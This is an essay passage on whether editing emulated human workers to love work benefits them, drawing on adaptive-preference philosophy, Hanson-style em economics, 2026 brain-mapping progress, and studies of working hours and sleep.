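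An edited worker may be right about how she feels, but it is harder to settle whether her satisfaction shows that the edit was good for her. Philosophers and economists have long argued about a similar problem in people who come to want only what they can get. They call a preference formed in response to restricted options an adaptive preference.

### The fox and the contented poor

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) introduced the term with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes does not make him worse off. Elster objects, there and in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), that the fox thinks the grapes sour only because he cannot have them. His distaste is therefore a poor reason for keeping them from him.

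The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. In a 1985 passage that appears in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he says a person who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on happiness after learning to have "realistic" desires. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who did not complain when a brick kiln paid women less for heavier work and refused to promote them. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government awareness programme, they grew much more discontented and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. But they were glad of the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

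A doctor could have detected these women's malnutrition even though they were content, because it damages the body. A similar examination could not show that the translator is badly off, because her virtual body is healthy and all she has lost is a weekly sail that she no longer wants. Sen and Nussbaum show that satisfied people can be badly off, but someone who thinks that the translator is badly off still has to explain what she is missing.

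### Drifting into a preference and planning one

Elster objects to preferences changing to fit circumstances only when this happens without the person noticing, as the discomfort of wanting too much wears the desire away. He contrasts this with character planning, recommended by the Stoics and Buddhists, in which a person understands the frustration and deliberately sets out to want something else. People whose preferences change unnoticed often give up more than they need to and disparage whatever is out of reach, while those who plan the change can stop at the right point and usually try to appreciate what they have. For example, a man in a disappointing marriage might adapt without noticing by dwelling on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he might deliberately learn to appreciate his wife's good points.

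The translator knew that the fee had fallen and chose the edit as a remedy, so she looks like a planner. Elster adds that planning does not guarantee autonomy, because the desire behind it may be a compulsion, as in someone addicted to willpower. He also condemns deliberately manipulating another person's wants. If a lender drew up the specification for the edit and the translator only signed it, the lender did much of the planning. Elster thought it implausible that rulers could make their subjects content by setting out to do so, but an employer with a good technician could do this to an emulated worker by editing her.

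Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly distinguishes drifting into a preference from planning it. Conscious choice cannot be the whole difference, since hunger and sleepiness also arise unchosen and do no harm to autonomy. Colburn proposes that the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly keep calling the grapes sour if he admitted he did so because they were too high. The translator, however, can read the technician's notes and still not want a day off. She passes Colburn's test, but only because an edit can change a desire without deceiving anyone.

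Elster tentatively suggests another check. When someone's options shrink, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, but she should not reverse a strict preference. He imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside would rather be a guard than be free.

By this standard, the translator's edit is acceptable if it leaves her indifferent between working and sailing, but not if it makes her prefer to work. If the fee returned to 2.4, the indifferent translator would go sailing when a friend invited her, but the one who preferred work would decline. The milder edit would be enough to stop her hating the seventh day, but a lender who wants her to keep working that day after the fee recovers would have a reason to insist on the stronger one.

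Elster also argues that necessity cannot have shaped a person's want if she knows she is free to do otherwise. This is plausible for the fox, who might find the grapes sweet again if somebody brought a ladder, and Elster treats such reversibility as typical of adaptive preferences. But a permanent edit can outlast the shortage that led to it. The translator would therefore pass this test once the fee recovered, even though necessity had produced her preference.

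### Better conditions and reflection

According to LibreTexts, the philosopher Serene Khader has argued that Elster's account does not fit every case people call adaptive. She considers a preference adaptive in the worrying sense if it is incompatible with the person's basic welfare and causally connected to the oppressive conditions in which it formed. One sign of that connection is that the preference would disappear if the person had better conditions or learned relevant facts.

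The translator's case is doubtful on both counts. She still has twelve hours a day for sleep and company, so losing her day off may be compatible with basic welfare. An edit that also removed her interest in her friends would be a stronger candidate. It is also unclear whether a fall in the fee is oppression if nobody cheated or threatened her. Her preference would remain if the fee rose, but Khader treats a preference's disappearance under better conditions as only one possible sign of a causal connection. Better evidence of that connection is that she would never have asked for the edit if the fee had stayed at 2.4. For permanently edited minds, it is more useful to ask whether better conditions would have prevented the preference than whether they would remove it.

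It also matters when the preference changed. The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on a marriage to a financially stable man. It argues that the mother's preference for the marriage is a forced trade-off, though many writers would call it adaptive, and it reserves the term "adaptive preference" for psychological traits. The translator made a forced trade-off when she asked for the edit, since she still wanted her day off, and the edit then turned that trade-off into a trait. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) also argues that distinguishing such states matters when deciding how to intervene.

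Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. He starts from a presumption in their favour and uses the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. If the translator thinks over her new preference and endorses it, her preference passes Bruckner's test. He admits that not just any reflection will do, but says that requiring full information about every alternative would be too much. Nussbaum also thinks Elster's suspicion of adaptive preferences is too sweeping. Children who want to fly like birds, or to be the best opera singer in the world, mostly drop the idea without deliberately planning to, and they are probably better off.

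Nussbaum discusses a more demanding kind of reflection, proposed by the philosopher Richard Brandt. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive clear and repeated attention to the facts, free from pressure and rewards. His examples include a man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and later became wealthy, but still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes, to his family's distress. Brandt expected this exaggerated desire to fade once the man understood its cause. If the fee recovered, the translator would resemble this man, because she would still be working to meet a shortage that was over. But she already knows why she has no wish for days off, and knowing it does not bring the wish back. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call the man's thrift "exaggerated" without some view of how much thrift is good for a person. Calling the translator's hard work excessive would likewise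 require a view of how much work is good for her.

Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes do not. The translator might fail this test if she still believed that friends need whole days together and matter more than money, yet never felt like spending a day with them. The technician could remove the incoherence by removing those beliefs too, but this would help the translator pass the test only by taking away more of what she cared about. Reflection has the same weakness as a test, because the more an edit changes someone's outlook, the less she has left to criticise it with.

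### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two professors. Ann has made herself exceptionally hardworking. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is now as devoted to philosophy as Ann and, on reflection, endorses her new values just as fully.

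Most people think that something has gone wrong in Beth's case but not in Ann's. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) says that Beth's treatment appears to undermine her autonomy. This is a problem for Harry Frankfurt's theory that a person acts freely if she acts on a desire she wants to act on. As Taylor Cyr explains, critics reply that a manipulated person can meet that condition and still seem unfree. Colburn borrows a more ordinary example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes but wishes she were less disobedient. Her wish fits her upbringing, and her reluctance may be more independent than the wish.

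Mele's case concerns freedom rather than welfare, and Beth might be unfree but better off. But the case shows why her approval is weak evidence that she is better off. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of workers whose edit was good for them later approve of it, and so do 95% of those whose edit was bad for them. An observer who initially thought an edit equally likely to be good or bad should be only 51% confident that it was good after learning that the worker approves of it, but 83% confident that it was bad after learning that the worker regrets it. Regret is stronger evidence in this example because it is five times as common after a bad edit as after a good one, while approval is about equally common after both.

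A worker's approval of an edit is stronger evidence that it was good for her when it rests on values the edit didn't change. Suppose an edit changes only a translator's attitude to days off. If she later judges by her old standards that she is still a good friend, that is some evidence for the edit. Her clan could also start an unedited copy from an old file and ask what it thought of her new life. But that copy would still want days off to go sailing, so its judgment would reflect the preferences she had before the edit.

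Elster describes a similar stalemate about the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people preferred pre-industrial life while they lived it, and industrial life once they were used to it. Their rankings alone can't show which life was better, but someone who can measure and add up satisfaction can choose the more satisfying one. Elster rejects this method because it would let a large dose of tranquillisers solve any social problem, and he thinks autonomy must sometimes matter more than contentment. But if only happiness makes a life go well, the translator's satisfaction is strong evidence that the edit was good for her, provided that her reports are accurate and that she is comparing the edit with a miserable seven-day week.

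The comparison also matters if Beth agreed to the procedure. Suppose the dean tells her that he will dismiss her unless she accepts Ann's values, and she consents. His influence is no longer covert, and he is now using a threat, which 1000-Word Philosophy distinguishes from manipulation. But Beth may still lack autonomy. David Zimmerman (2003) argues in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* that people can sometimes compromise their own autonomy by inducing preferences in themselves.

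Beth consented while she still had her old values, so her consent, unlike her later approval, shows that the edited life was better than unemployment by those values. It does not show that the edited life was better than the one she had before the threat. The translator might similarly have ranked her options, from best to worst, as the old six-day week, an edited seven-day week, an unedited seven-day week, and losing her hardware. Once the fee fell and the six-day week was no longer possible, the edit was good for her compared with her other remaining options, but by her earlier values it left her worse off than before.

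### A copy that never chose anything

A year later, the translator's clan makes a copy of her. From the start, the copy has no wish for days off and remembers asking a technician to remove that wish, but it never made the choice itself. If the copy counts as the same person, it can perhaps inherit her decision along with her memories. The table shows how the tests apply if the copy counts as a new person.

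| Test | The translator | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or not (Elster) | Planned, unless a lender dictated the edit | It neither planned nor drifted; others settled its preferences |
| No reversal of a strict preference (Elster) | Passes if the edit left her indifferent | Passes, since it has no earlier preference of its own |
| No covert influence (Colburn) | Passes | Passes if it keeps the memory of the edit |
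| Basic welfare and oppressive conditions (Khader) | Doubtful | Also doubtful, and its own conditions may be better |
| Endorsement on reflection (Bruckner) | Passes | Passes |
| Coherent preferences (Bovens) | Depends on what else the edit changed | The same |

The copy does as well as the translator on most of these tests, even though it had no say. It is less like Beth, who lost values of her own, than like the person in another of Mele's examples, who grows from a zygote that a goddess designed so that the adult would do what she intends. Garnett (2015) sets out the challenge such cases pose, which is close to Petersen's point about duplicates: if natural forces can shape people without making them unfree, perhaps a designer can too. This is a good reason not to treat the copy's preferences as worthless merely because someone else selected them.

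But the copy's satisfaction is no better as evidence about the edit. Without the edit, the clan might have run an older file or made no copy at all, so the copy cannot easily say that the edit improved its life. Its happiness is evidence that its life is worth living, which is what Petersen's defence of happy servants requires. If the clan makes 10,000 copies and all of them are content, an inspector learns little more than from the first. They all have the same edited attitudes, which come from a decision that one translator made in a bad month.

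### Is it paternalistic to doubt her?

The translator could reasonably resent this. She is an intelligent adult who knows what happened to her, and strangers are telling her that her happiness doesn't count. Nussbaum considers the same complaint against feminists who criticise what poor women say they want. She rejects the view that all existing preferences deserve equal weight in politics, because it would leave Jayamma's unjust wage in place as long as she accepted it. She also rejects the opposite view, that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. She proposes that governments secure people's capability to live well and leave them to decide whether to use it. On that view, the translator should have an income that would let her take a day off, but nobody should make her take one.

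Her complaint is justified against anyone who would force her to rest, and against a reformer who would restore her old wish without her consent, since that would be much like what the dean did to Beth. The old wish has no special authority just because it came first, and she probably didn't choose it either.

The charge of paternalism does not show that an edited worker's satisfaction proves the edit was good for her. People can respect her wishes, and leave her alone to follow them, without agreeing that it was. This distinction matters most to workers who have not yet had the edit. A lender might point to thousands of contented edited translators and tell the next applicant that she will be glad afterwards. But the applicant still wants her days off, and her preference deserves as much respect as theirs. It would also be paternalistic to overrule her because she would think differently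 after the edit.

Nussbaum's proposal protects that applicant better than it protects the translator. The women in Andhra Pradesh could come to want clean water once they saw they might get it. An edited translator with a guaranteed day off would probably spend it translating, so the guarantee would do her little good unless she could reverse the edit.

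## Whether competition would be strong enough to require edits

An applicant who wants to keep her days off can turn the lender down, provided she can still pay for her hardware afterwards. Competition can make an edit profitable without making it necessary. The edit becomes necessary when edited rivals push pay below what an unedited mind needs to keep running, which will happen only under certain conditions:

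- Copying is cheap and the law permits it.
- Employers need human-like minds, because no other machine does the work for less.
- Technicians can improve those minds in ways that employers could not match simply by choosing whom to copy, and when.
- Most workers have no income except their wages.

Copying law matters because it affects how low pay can fall. Suppose a limit on copying keeps an accountant's fee at 10 units an hour, and the hardware she runs on costs 1 unit an hour, day and night. If she works 12 hours a day, she earns 120 units and pays 24 for hardware. An edit that let her work 16 hours would raise her earnings to 160, so a lender might well offer it, but refusing would only leave her less rich. At a fee of 2 units an hour, 12 hours of work would only just cover the hardware, so refusing could lead to her death.

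In *The Age of Em*, Hanson leaves the exact law open and assumes that people usually create emulations for jobs worth a few times the hardware cost. He thinks only strong global coordination could prevent this, and that such coordination would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman also expects piracy to be a problem. Pirates would gain far more by copying workers than they do by copying software today, because labour would make up a much larger share of business costs.

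If copying is free, workers would earn little more than subsistence. A commenter on a review of Hanson's book guesses that emulations would typically earn about 10% above it. A margin of that size would protect the accountant only from small improvements in her rivals. She breaks even at 2 units an hour, so she would earn 2.2. If edited rivals worked 13 hours a day and kept the same 10% margin, the fee would fall to 2.03 and she could carry on, but if they worked 14 hours, it would fall to 1.89, which is below her break-even point.

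### A fresh copy instead of an edit

An employer has less reason to edit away a worker's need for rest if it can get a rested worker without paying for the rest. It could do this with Hanson's spurs, which are copies that start with the workday and end or retire by its close. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says most emulations would be spurs lasting only a few hours. Shulman's version, a copy of a worker saved at peak alertness, also avoids late-afternoon fatigue.

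An edit that lengthens the working day from 12 hours to 20 cuts an ordinary worker's break-even wage from 2 units an hour to 1.2. It saves almost nothing on a spur, which already costs only about 1.01 units an hour. If spurs do 90% of all working hours and longer-lived emulations do the rest, the edit cuts the cost of a hundred hours of work from about 111 units to 103, or only about 7%.

This average includes both jobs that spurs can do and jobs that they cannot, and in the second group an edited worker still undercuts an unedited one by 40%. Spurs reduce the number of workers under pressure to edit away rest, but they do not ease the pressure on those who still face it.

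Copying a worker from a peak state also removes the need for some edits that would improve concentration. Suppose a translator averages 6 pages an hour over a day but manages 10 in her best hour. An edit that kept her at her best all day would raise her output by two-thirds. A firm that copies her from the start of her best hour already gets 10 pages an hour, so it would pay nothing for that edit, but it would still pay for one that raised her best from 10 pages to 11. Similarly, if she sometimes loves translating, the firm can copy her at such a moment, and an edit is useful only if it makes her keener than she has ever been.

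Employers can choose among people as well as moments. Caplan argues on Econlib that employers would copy humble workaholics, who might need no editing. But selecting for one trait limits selection for others. An employer that picks 1,000 people from 8 billion takes one in eight million. Suppose love of work and ability are unrelated. If the employer accepts only the one person in a thousand who loves work most, it can then pick only the most able one in eight thousand of those who remain. If an edit supplied the love of work, the employer could pick the most able one in eight million. So a safe and cheap edit would have some value even with billions of candidates.

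Spurs also require workers who accept a very short life. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. Sixteen of them at least leaned towards thinking that a full emulation would be a genuine revival of the person. They might still refuse to be spurs. McKenzie and colleagues explain that some supporters of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it would be death. Others think ending a copy is acceptable if the memories survive, but a spur's memories of its task are usually lost. If too few capable people accepted such endings, employers would have a reason to edit workers' attitude to being ended instead of their need for rest.

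### Work that needs a continuous memory

A spur can translate a lease or check a calculation if everything it needs is on the page. It is less useful to managers, scientists and others whose every step depends on what they learned from the last. Hanson imagines very fast programmers, alone or in small teams, who spend their subjective lifetimes building a single software system.

Employers may be able to use short-lived copies even for work that takes long preparation. Suppose an emulated lawyer reads a case file for 10 hours and rests for 12, and then 100 copies of her each draft one part of the argument in an hour. Her rest adds only 0.12 hours of running time to each hour of drafting. Employers can spread a worker's decades of earlier experience across many copies in the same way.

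A month of difficult negotiations is different because a negotiator can remember the first 29 days only if she has lived through them, and she uses hardware during the nights in between too. She could write notes for a fresh copy each morning, but they might not convey which of the other side's threats sounded like a bluff. If a single negotiator has to attend throughout, an edit that reduces how much rest she needs at night saves money every day.

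Editing could also make continuous workers competitive with spurs for some jobs. A continuous worker who costs 2 units an hour can compete with a spur at 1.01 only if her memory of earlier days nearly doubles the value of her work. If an edit cuts her cost to 1.2, her memory needs to add only about 19%. Some employers would then switch from spurs to edited continuous workers. The 7% saving calculated above is therefore too low, because it assumes that spurs keep the same share of the work.

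### How far technicians could edit a mind

Hanson thinks complexity will limit technicians to a modest set of tweaks and make emulations unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. The features most deeply built into human minds should last longest, including those that support social interaction and those we share with most other mammals.

This is reassuring about Bostrom's scenario of minds split into separate modules, but much less so about leisure. Hanson thinks emulations are more likely to have weaker *inclinations*, for example towards art, sex or parenting. He mentions that employers or emulations might suppress sexual desire, as in eunuchs. An edit to make emulations love work could be similar. The accountant could still be able to enjoy an evening with friends but seldom want one. A technician could make this edit without understanding friendship, by finding a change that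 weakens her wish for it but doesn't harm her work.

The mass trial and error that Shulman proposes could find such a change. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 makes workers more productive without serious harm, and testing each alteration takes 1,000 subjective hours. Finding a success would take about 10 million subjective hours on average. If 10 million workers then used the alteration, the search would cost as much per worker as running that worker for an hour. The search would also probably leave thousands of minds impaired or mentally ill.

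The search would cost more if every clan needed its own edit. Shulman allows that some improvements might depend on peculiarities of the mind in which researchers found them. With 1,000 clans, the search might then cost 10 billion units, although the largest clans could still afford it. Testing for slow side effects would also add to the cost. An edit that looked harmless for 1,000 hours might cause a breakdown after 20,000, and testing for that long would multiply the cost of each trial by 20. Running the test faster would finish it sooner but would not reduce the hardware cost. All these costs depend on how rare successful edits are, which nobody knows.

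### What brain models can do in 2026

Researchers cannot yet settle by experiment whether competition would be strong enough to require edits, because no one has a working emulation of a mammal's mind. They have made the most progress with small animals. In September 2026, a team published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the team plans to map two kinds of fish next and sees mice and humans as more ambitious later projects.

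A connectome is a map of which neurons connect and at how many points, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how researchers at Berkeley filled the gaps in a 2024 model of the fly brain. They took the wiring from a connectome, used image-based predictions of which connections excite and which inhibit, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

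In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain model to a virtual body that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The Decoder notes in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model came from the 2024 research and that Eon had not released the new link to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In September, after a wave of online videos appeared to show fly connectomes playing video games, Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations whose source he could find, the fly's wiring did not handle every step from sensation to movement. Achieving that with an intact connectome remains a research problem.

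Human brains are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human brain sample mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had identified roughly 16,000 cells in it but fully checked only 104 neurons. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

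That price may keep falling. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from January 2026, suggests that new imaging and tracing methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 estimate put the cost of human proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. According to the essay, the first human emulation is likely in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. A 2024 simulation at Fudan University included 86 billion neurons, but the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and the simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed.

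Even brain preservation practitioners are unsure whether emulation will ever be technically able to revive people. Those whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed gave an average probability of 62% for people preserved by 2025, when told to assume that the preserved bodies would survive long enough. McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

Researchers can learn little from present brain models about edits that would make workers love work in particular. Neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of groups of neurons, help regulate sleep, mood and motivation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models leave them out. An emulation good enough to do a job would probably have to include them, and its operators could then try changing their levels. Nobody can tell from a fly model how much operators could change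 those levels before the worker became less useful.

### If AI does the work first

Hanson's economy also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. He assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations appear, which would leave a long period of high demand for emulated workers. "Halfway" has no agreed measure, but the assumption looks doubtful in 2026. AI systems already write, program and converse well enough to do paid work, while researchers have yet to emulate a fly convincingly. If a human emulation is decades away, AI would have to stall for emulations to arrive first. AI tools that trace neurons might bring emulations sooner, but those tools would be a result of AI's progress.

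In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers what happens to human pay once AI can do every job. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, and it falls as labour becomes more plentiful unless capital grows or technology improves enough to compensate.

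Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3. If AI doubles the supply of labour and nothing else changes, wages fall by 24%. If capital doubles too, they fall by only 7%. They still fall because *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, which reflects some input in fixed supply, such as land. To keep wages level, technology would have to improve by about 7% with each doubling of both labour and capital.

Barnett thinks technology might well improve that fast for many years, even after AI is in wide use, but he argues that it cannot do so forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His guess, which does not come from the formula, is that there is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He assumes that AI can replace people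 in every task, that some essential inputs stay scarce, and that innovation eventually slows.

Emulations would benefit less than humans from a period of rising pay. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy where investors can make as many machine workers as they want, so better technology produces more workers instead of higher pay. If a shortage of computers drives wages up, a human can spend the increase on food or housing, but an emulation has to spend it on rent for the computer it runs on.

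AI could create pressure to edit emulations or remove it, depending on its price. If AI does an hour's worth of accounting for 1.5 units, an emulated accountant who works 12 hours a day cannot match that price, but one edited to work 16 hours just can. At 0.5 units, loving the job would not be enough, because even an emulation that never rested would cost 1 unit an hour and would have to work twice as fast to compete. Edits would then help emulations only while the price of AI stayed between the break-even wages of edited and unedited workers.

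Barnett expects AI to become very cheap to run compared with people. Humans tire, are often lazy and have limited memory and concentration, because they did not evolve for modern jobs. An AI without these weaknesses would produce more from the same energy, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain. It would already have many of the traits that an editor would be trying to give the accountant. If Barnett is right, edits might keep emulated workers competitive for only a short period, or that period might be over before the first emulations arrive.

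In Hanson's growth model, human wages can keep rising with the whole economy if some customers value being served by a real person. The wage in these jobs is a fixed share of total output divided by the number of people who can do them. Emulations would benefit only if customers accepted them as human. Copying would then increase the number of workers and lower the wage again, so these jobs are safer for biological humans than for emulations.

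### Income that does not come from work

Low wages force an edit only on those who live on wages. Barnett stresses that humans could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Hanson's growth model also implies this, as long as humans keep a constant share of capital. In one version of the model, people choose their hours and work less once wages are negligible compared with their other income.

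An emulation with enough capital would be equally free to refuse an edit. If rivals who work 20 hours a day push the fee to 1.2 units an hour, an accountant who works 12 hours earns 14.4 units a day, 9.6 short of her 24-unit hardware bill. She can keep working 12 hours if her investments pay the difference. Suppose the economy doubles every 30 days, roughly as Hanson expects, and capital earns the same rate, about 2.3% a day. If she runs at ordinary human speed, she would need only about 415 units of capital, the price of 17 days of hardware.

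A faster mind would need much larger savings to cover the same shortfall. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks typical, uses a thousand days' worth of hardware in one calendar day, but its investments still earn returns in calendar time. It would need a whole career's savings, equal to about 47 subjective years of hardware costs, while a few weeks' savings could protect a slow mind.

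Many workers might have no capital at all. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) discuss a future in which machines strip human expertise of its economic value. They point out that the labour market spreads income widely because most adults can earn a significant amount. Capital ownership would have to be just as widespread to spread income as widely, and copying makes that harder. A copy financed by a lender starts with a debt instead of shares. If the accountant splits her investments equally with a new copy, each gets 4.8 units a day and neither can cover the shortfall.

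A lineage therefore loses its protection if it grows faster than its assets, but can keep it by making few copies. Most workers would come from the lineages that made many copies, so most might depend on wages even if many other minds never had to work. Hanson expects clans to pool their finances, and a rich clan could pay for its members' rest out of common funds. But the same money could pay for more copies, so members would keep their time off only if the clan agreed not to spend the money on copying.

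## Evidence from human workers on motivation, rest, output and pay

A clan that spends its common funds on copies instead of time off assumes that its members can do without that rest. Nobody can test this on an emulation yet, but people have worked very long weeks, slept little and taken low pay for jobs they love, and researchers have measured some of the results. Their studies bear on an assumption behind most of the break-even wages given so far, that an hour's work is worth the same however long the day.

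### What a longer week produces

When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in munitions factories, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee sent investigators to find out how the extra hours affected output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel 2014) reanalysed their records. Its main series has 122 weekly observations from a large factory in the English Midlands, mostly from 1916. It covers about 100 women turning fuse bodies, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men doing heavy labour and 15 boys boring caps. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week.

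Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week. Few observations lie beyond the peak, so Pencavel prefers the more cautious conclusion that output hardly changed with hours above 60. In weeks without a Sunday off, output was about 10% lower than in other weeks with the same total hours. He estimates that six eight-hour days produce slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

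The table applies the shape of this curve to an emulation whose hardware costs 1 unit an hour, or 168 units a week. It measures output in "fresh hours". One fresh hour is the amount the worker produces in an hour when working less than 49 hours a week.

| Hours worked per week | Output in fresh hours | Hardware cost per fresh hour |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 4.00 |
| 49 | 49 | 3.43 |
| 56 | 54.25 | 3.10 |
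| 63 | 56 | 3.00 |
| 70 | 54.25 | 3.10 |

A firm that pays a human by the hour gets less for its money once the week passes 49 hours. An emulation's hardware costs the same whether it works or rests, so the firm gets the most for its money from the week with the highest total output, which here is 63 hours. Competition would therefore push a mind that tires like these workers to work well over 48 hours a week, but not around the clock. Hanson's forecast of 72 hours is past the peak, although he expects employers to choose people with far more stamina than average.

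The table also shows why it matters whether an edit removes fatigue or only the wish to stop. If removing fatigue let the emulation work 112 hours a week at its fresh rate, the cost per fresh hour would fall from 3 units to 1.5. If a technician removed only the wish to stop, the emulation would keep working while its output fell. The translator whose wish for days off was removed went from 72 hours a week to 84, but if she tired as the munitions workers did, the seventh day would have earned her nothing.

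Much of the factory work was physical, and a virtual body need not have aching muscles. But Pencavel detected no difference between the slopes of the curves for heavy and light labour, which suggests that tired muscles were not the whole cause. The boys contributed only nine weeks of data, though, which is too little to settle this. The workers also slowed down despite strong reasons to keep going: most earned piece rates, and their country was at war. Pencavel adds that workers who fell ill from long hours dropped out of the records, so the figures may understate fatigue.

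Desk work may tire people less. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* summarises Collewet and Sauermann's (2017) study of a call centre, which covers 33,123 working days. When agents worked 1% longer in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls, with no threshold beyond which the gain collapsed. At that rate, going from eight hours to nine would yield about 11% more calls for 12.5% more time. However, the study compares longer and shorter days, and some fatigue may build up over weeks. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, returned to the munitions records to look at hours in adjacent weeks. He hypothesised that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover before the next, so their later work suffers. Nobody assigned hours at random in either workplace, so other differences between long and short days or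 weeks could explain part of the results.

Another set of munitions records gives 77 hourly shell counts for women who worked ten-and-a-half-hour shifts. In the two fitted equations flexible enough to show a rise, hourly output climbed for the first four and a half to six hours and then declined. An employer using short-lived copies of one of these women would therefore do better to save her several hours into the shift than when she arrived. It could then start each copy from that point and end it before the decline.

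Employers do not always discover what length of working week is most productive. In 1893 William Mather cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 and judged the change a success. Most private employers doubted him, and the 48-hour week became the norm in British industry only 25 years later. An owner of emulations could run copies of one worker for 40, 60 and 80 hours a week and compare their output. The owner would then be less likely to overwork them by mistake, but could also learn how much rest to take away without lowering output.

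### Short nights and people who seem to need less sleep

Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) kept healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights. The people allowed four or six hours did steadily worse on tests of attention and memory, and by the end they did as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. But after the first few days they reported feeling only slightly sleepier. Their pattern of sleep stages also did not change significantly over the fortnight, according to *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, so a record of their sleep would not have shown how badly they were doing.

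An emulation that inherited this weakness would judge its own need for rest poorly. One that loved its job might judge it even less accurately, because it would want to believe it was fit to continue. Its employer would have to test whether it needed rest instead of asking it.

Sleep also seems to restore different abilities in different ways. In *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, people spent five nights with four hours in bed, then had one recovery night of zero to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and the more mental work they got through, but their vigilance, sleepiness and mood did not follow the same pattern. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, twelve healthy men spent seven nights with four hours in bed. Their sustained attention declined and recovered faster than their executive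 processes, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. An edit that kept an emulation awake and quick might therefore leave it inattentive, and a short test of speed would not reveal the fault.

In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, well-rested people performed at a largely stable level for 16 hours after waking, while people on short sleep who had been up for 21 hours became slower and less vigilant. An unedited emulation might therefore manage long days if it slept properly between them. But staying alert in laboratory tests is easier than working for 16 hours, so the result shows only that time awake need not be what limits the working day.

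Whether an emulation would need sleep depends on why brains need it. Some of the harm from lost sleep is physical. Zhao, Zhao and Veasey (2017), in *Neural Consequences of Chronic Short Sleep*, review animal studies in which chronic short sleep injured certain types of neuron and killed some of them. They also report that a weekend of recovery may not restore everyone's vigilance. An emulation has no cells to injure, and its builders could leave this kind of damage out of the model.

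Other causes would be harder to leave out. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that experience strengthens the connections between neurons during the day, and that sleep weakens them again so that the brain can keep learning. If they are right, an emulation that learned as a human does would have the same need. Its operators could easily turn down the chemical signals that make it feel sleepy, but it might still need sleep, just as people do when caffeine blocks one of those signals.

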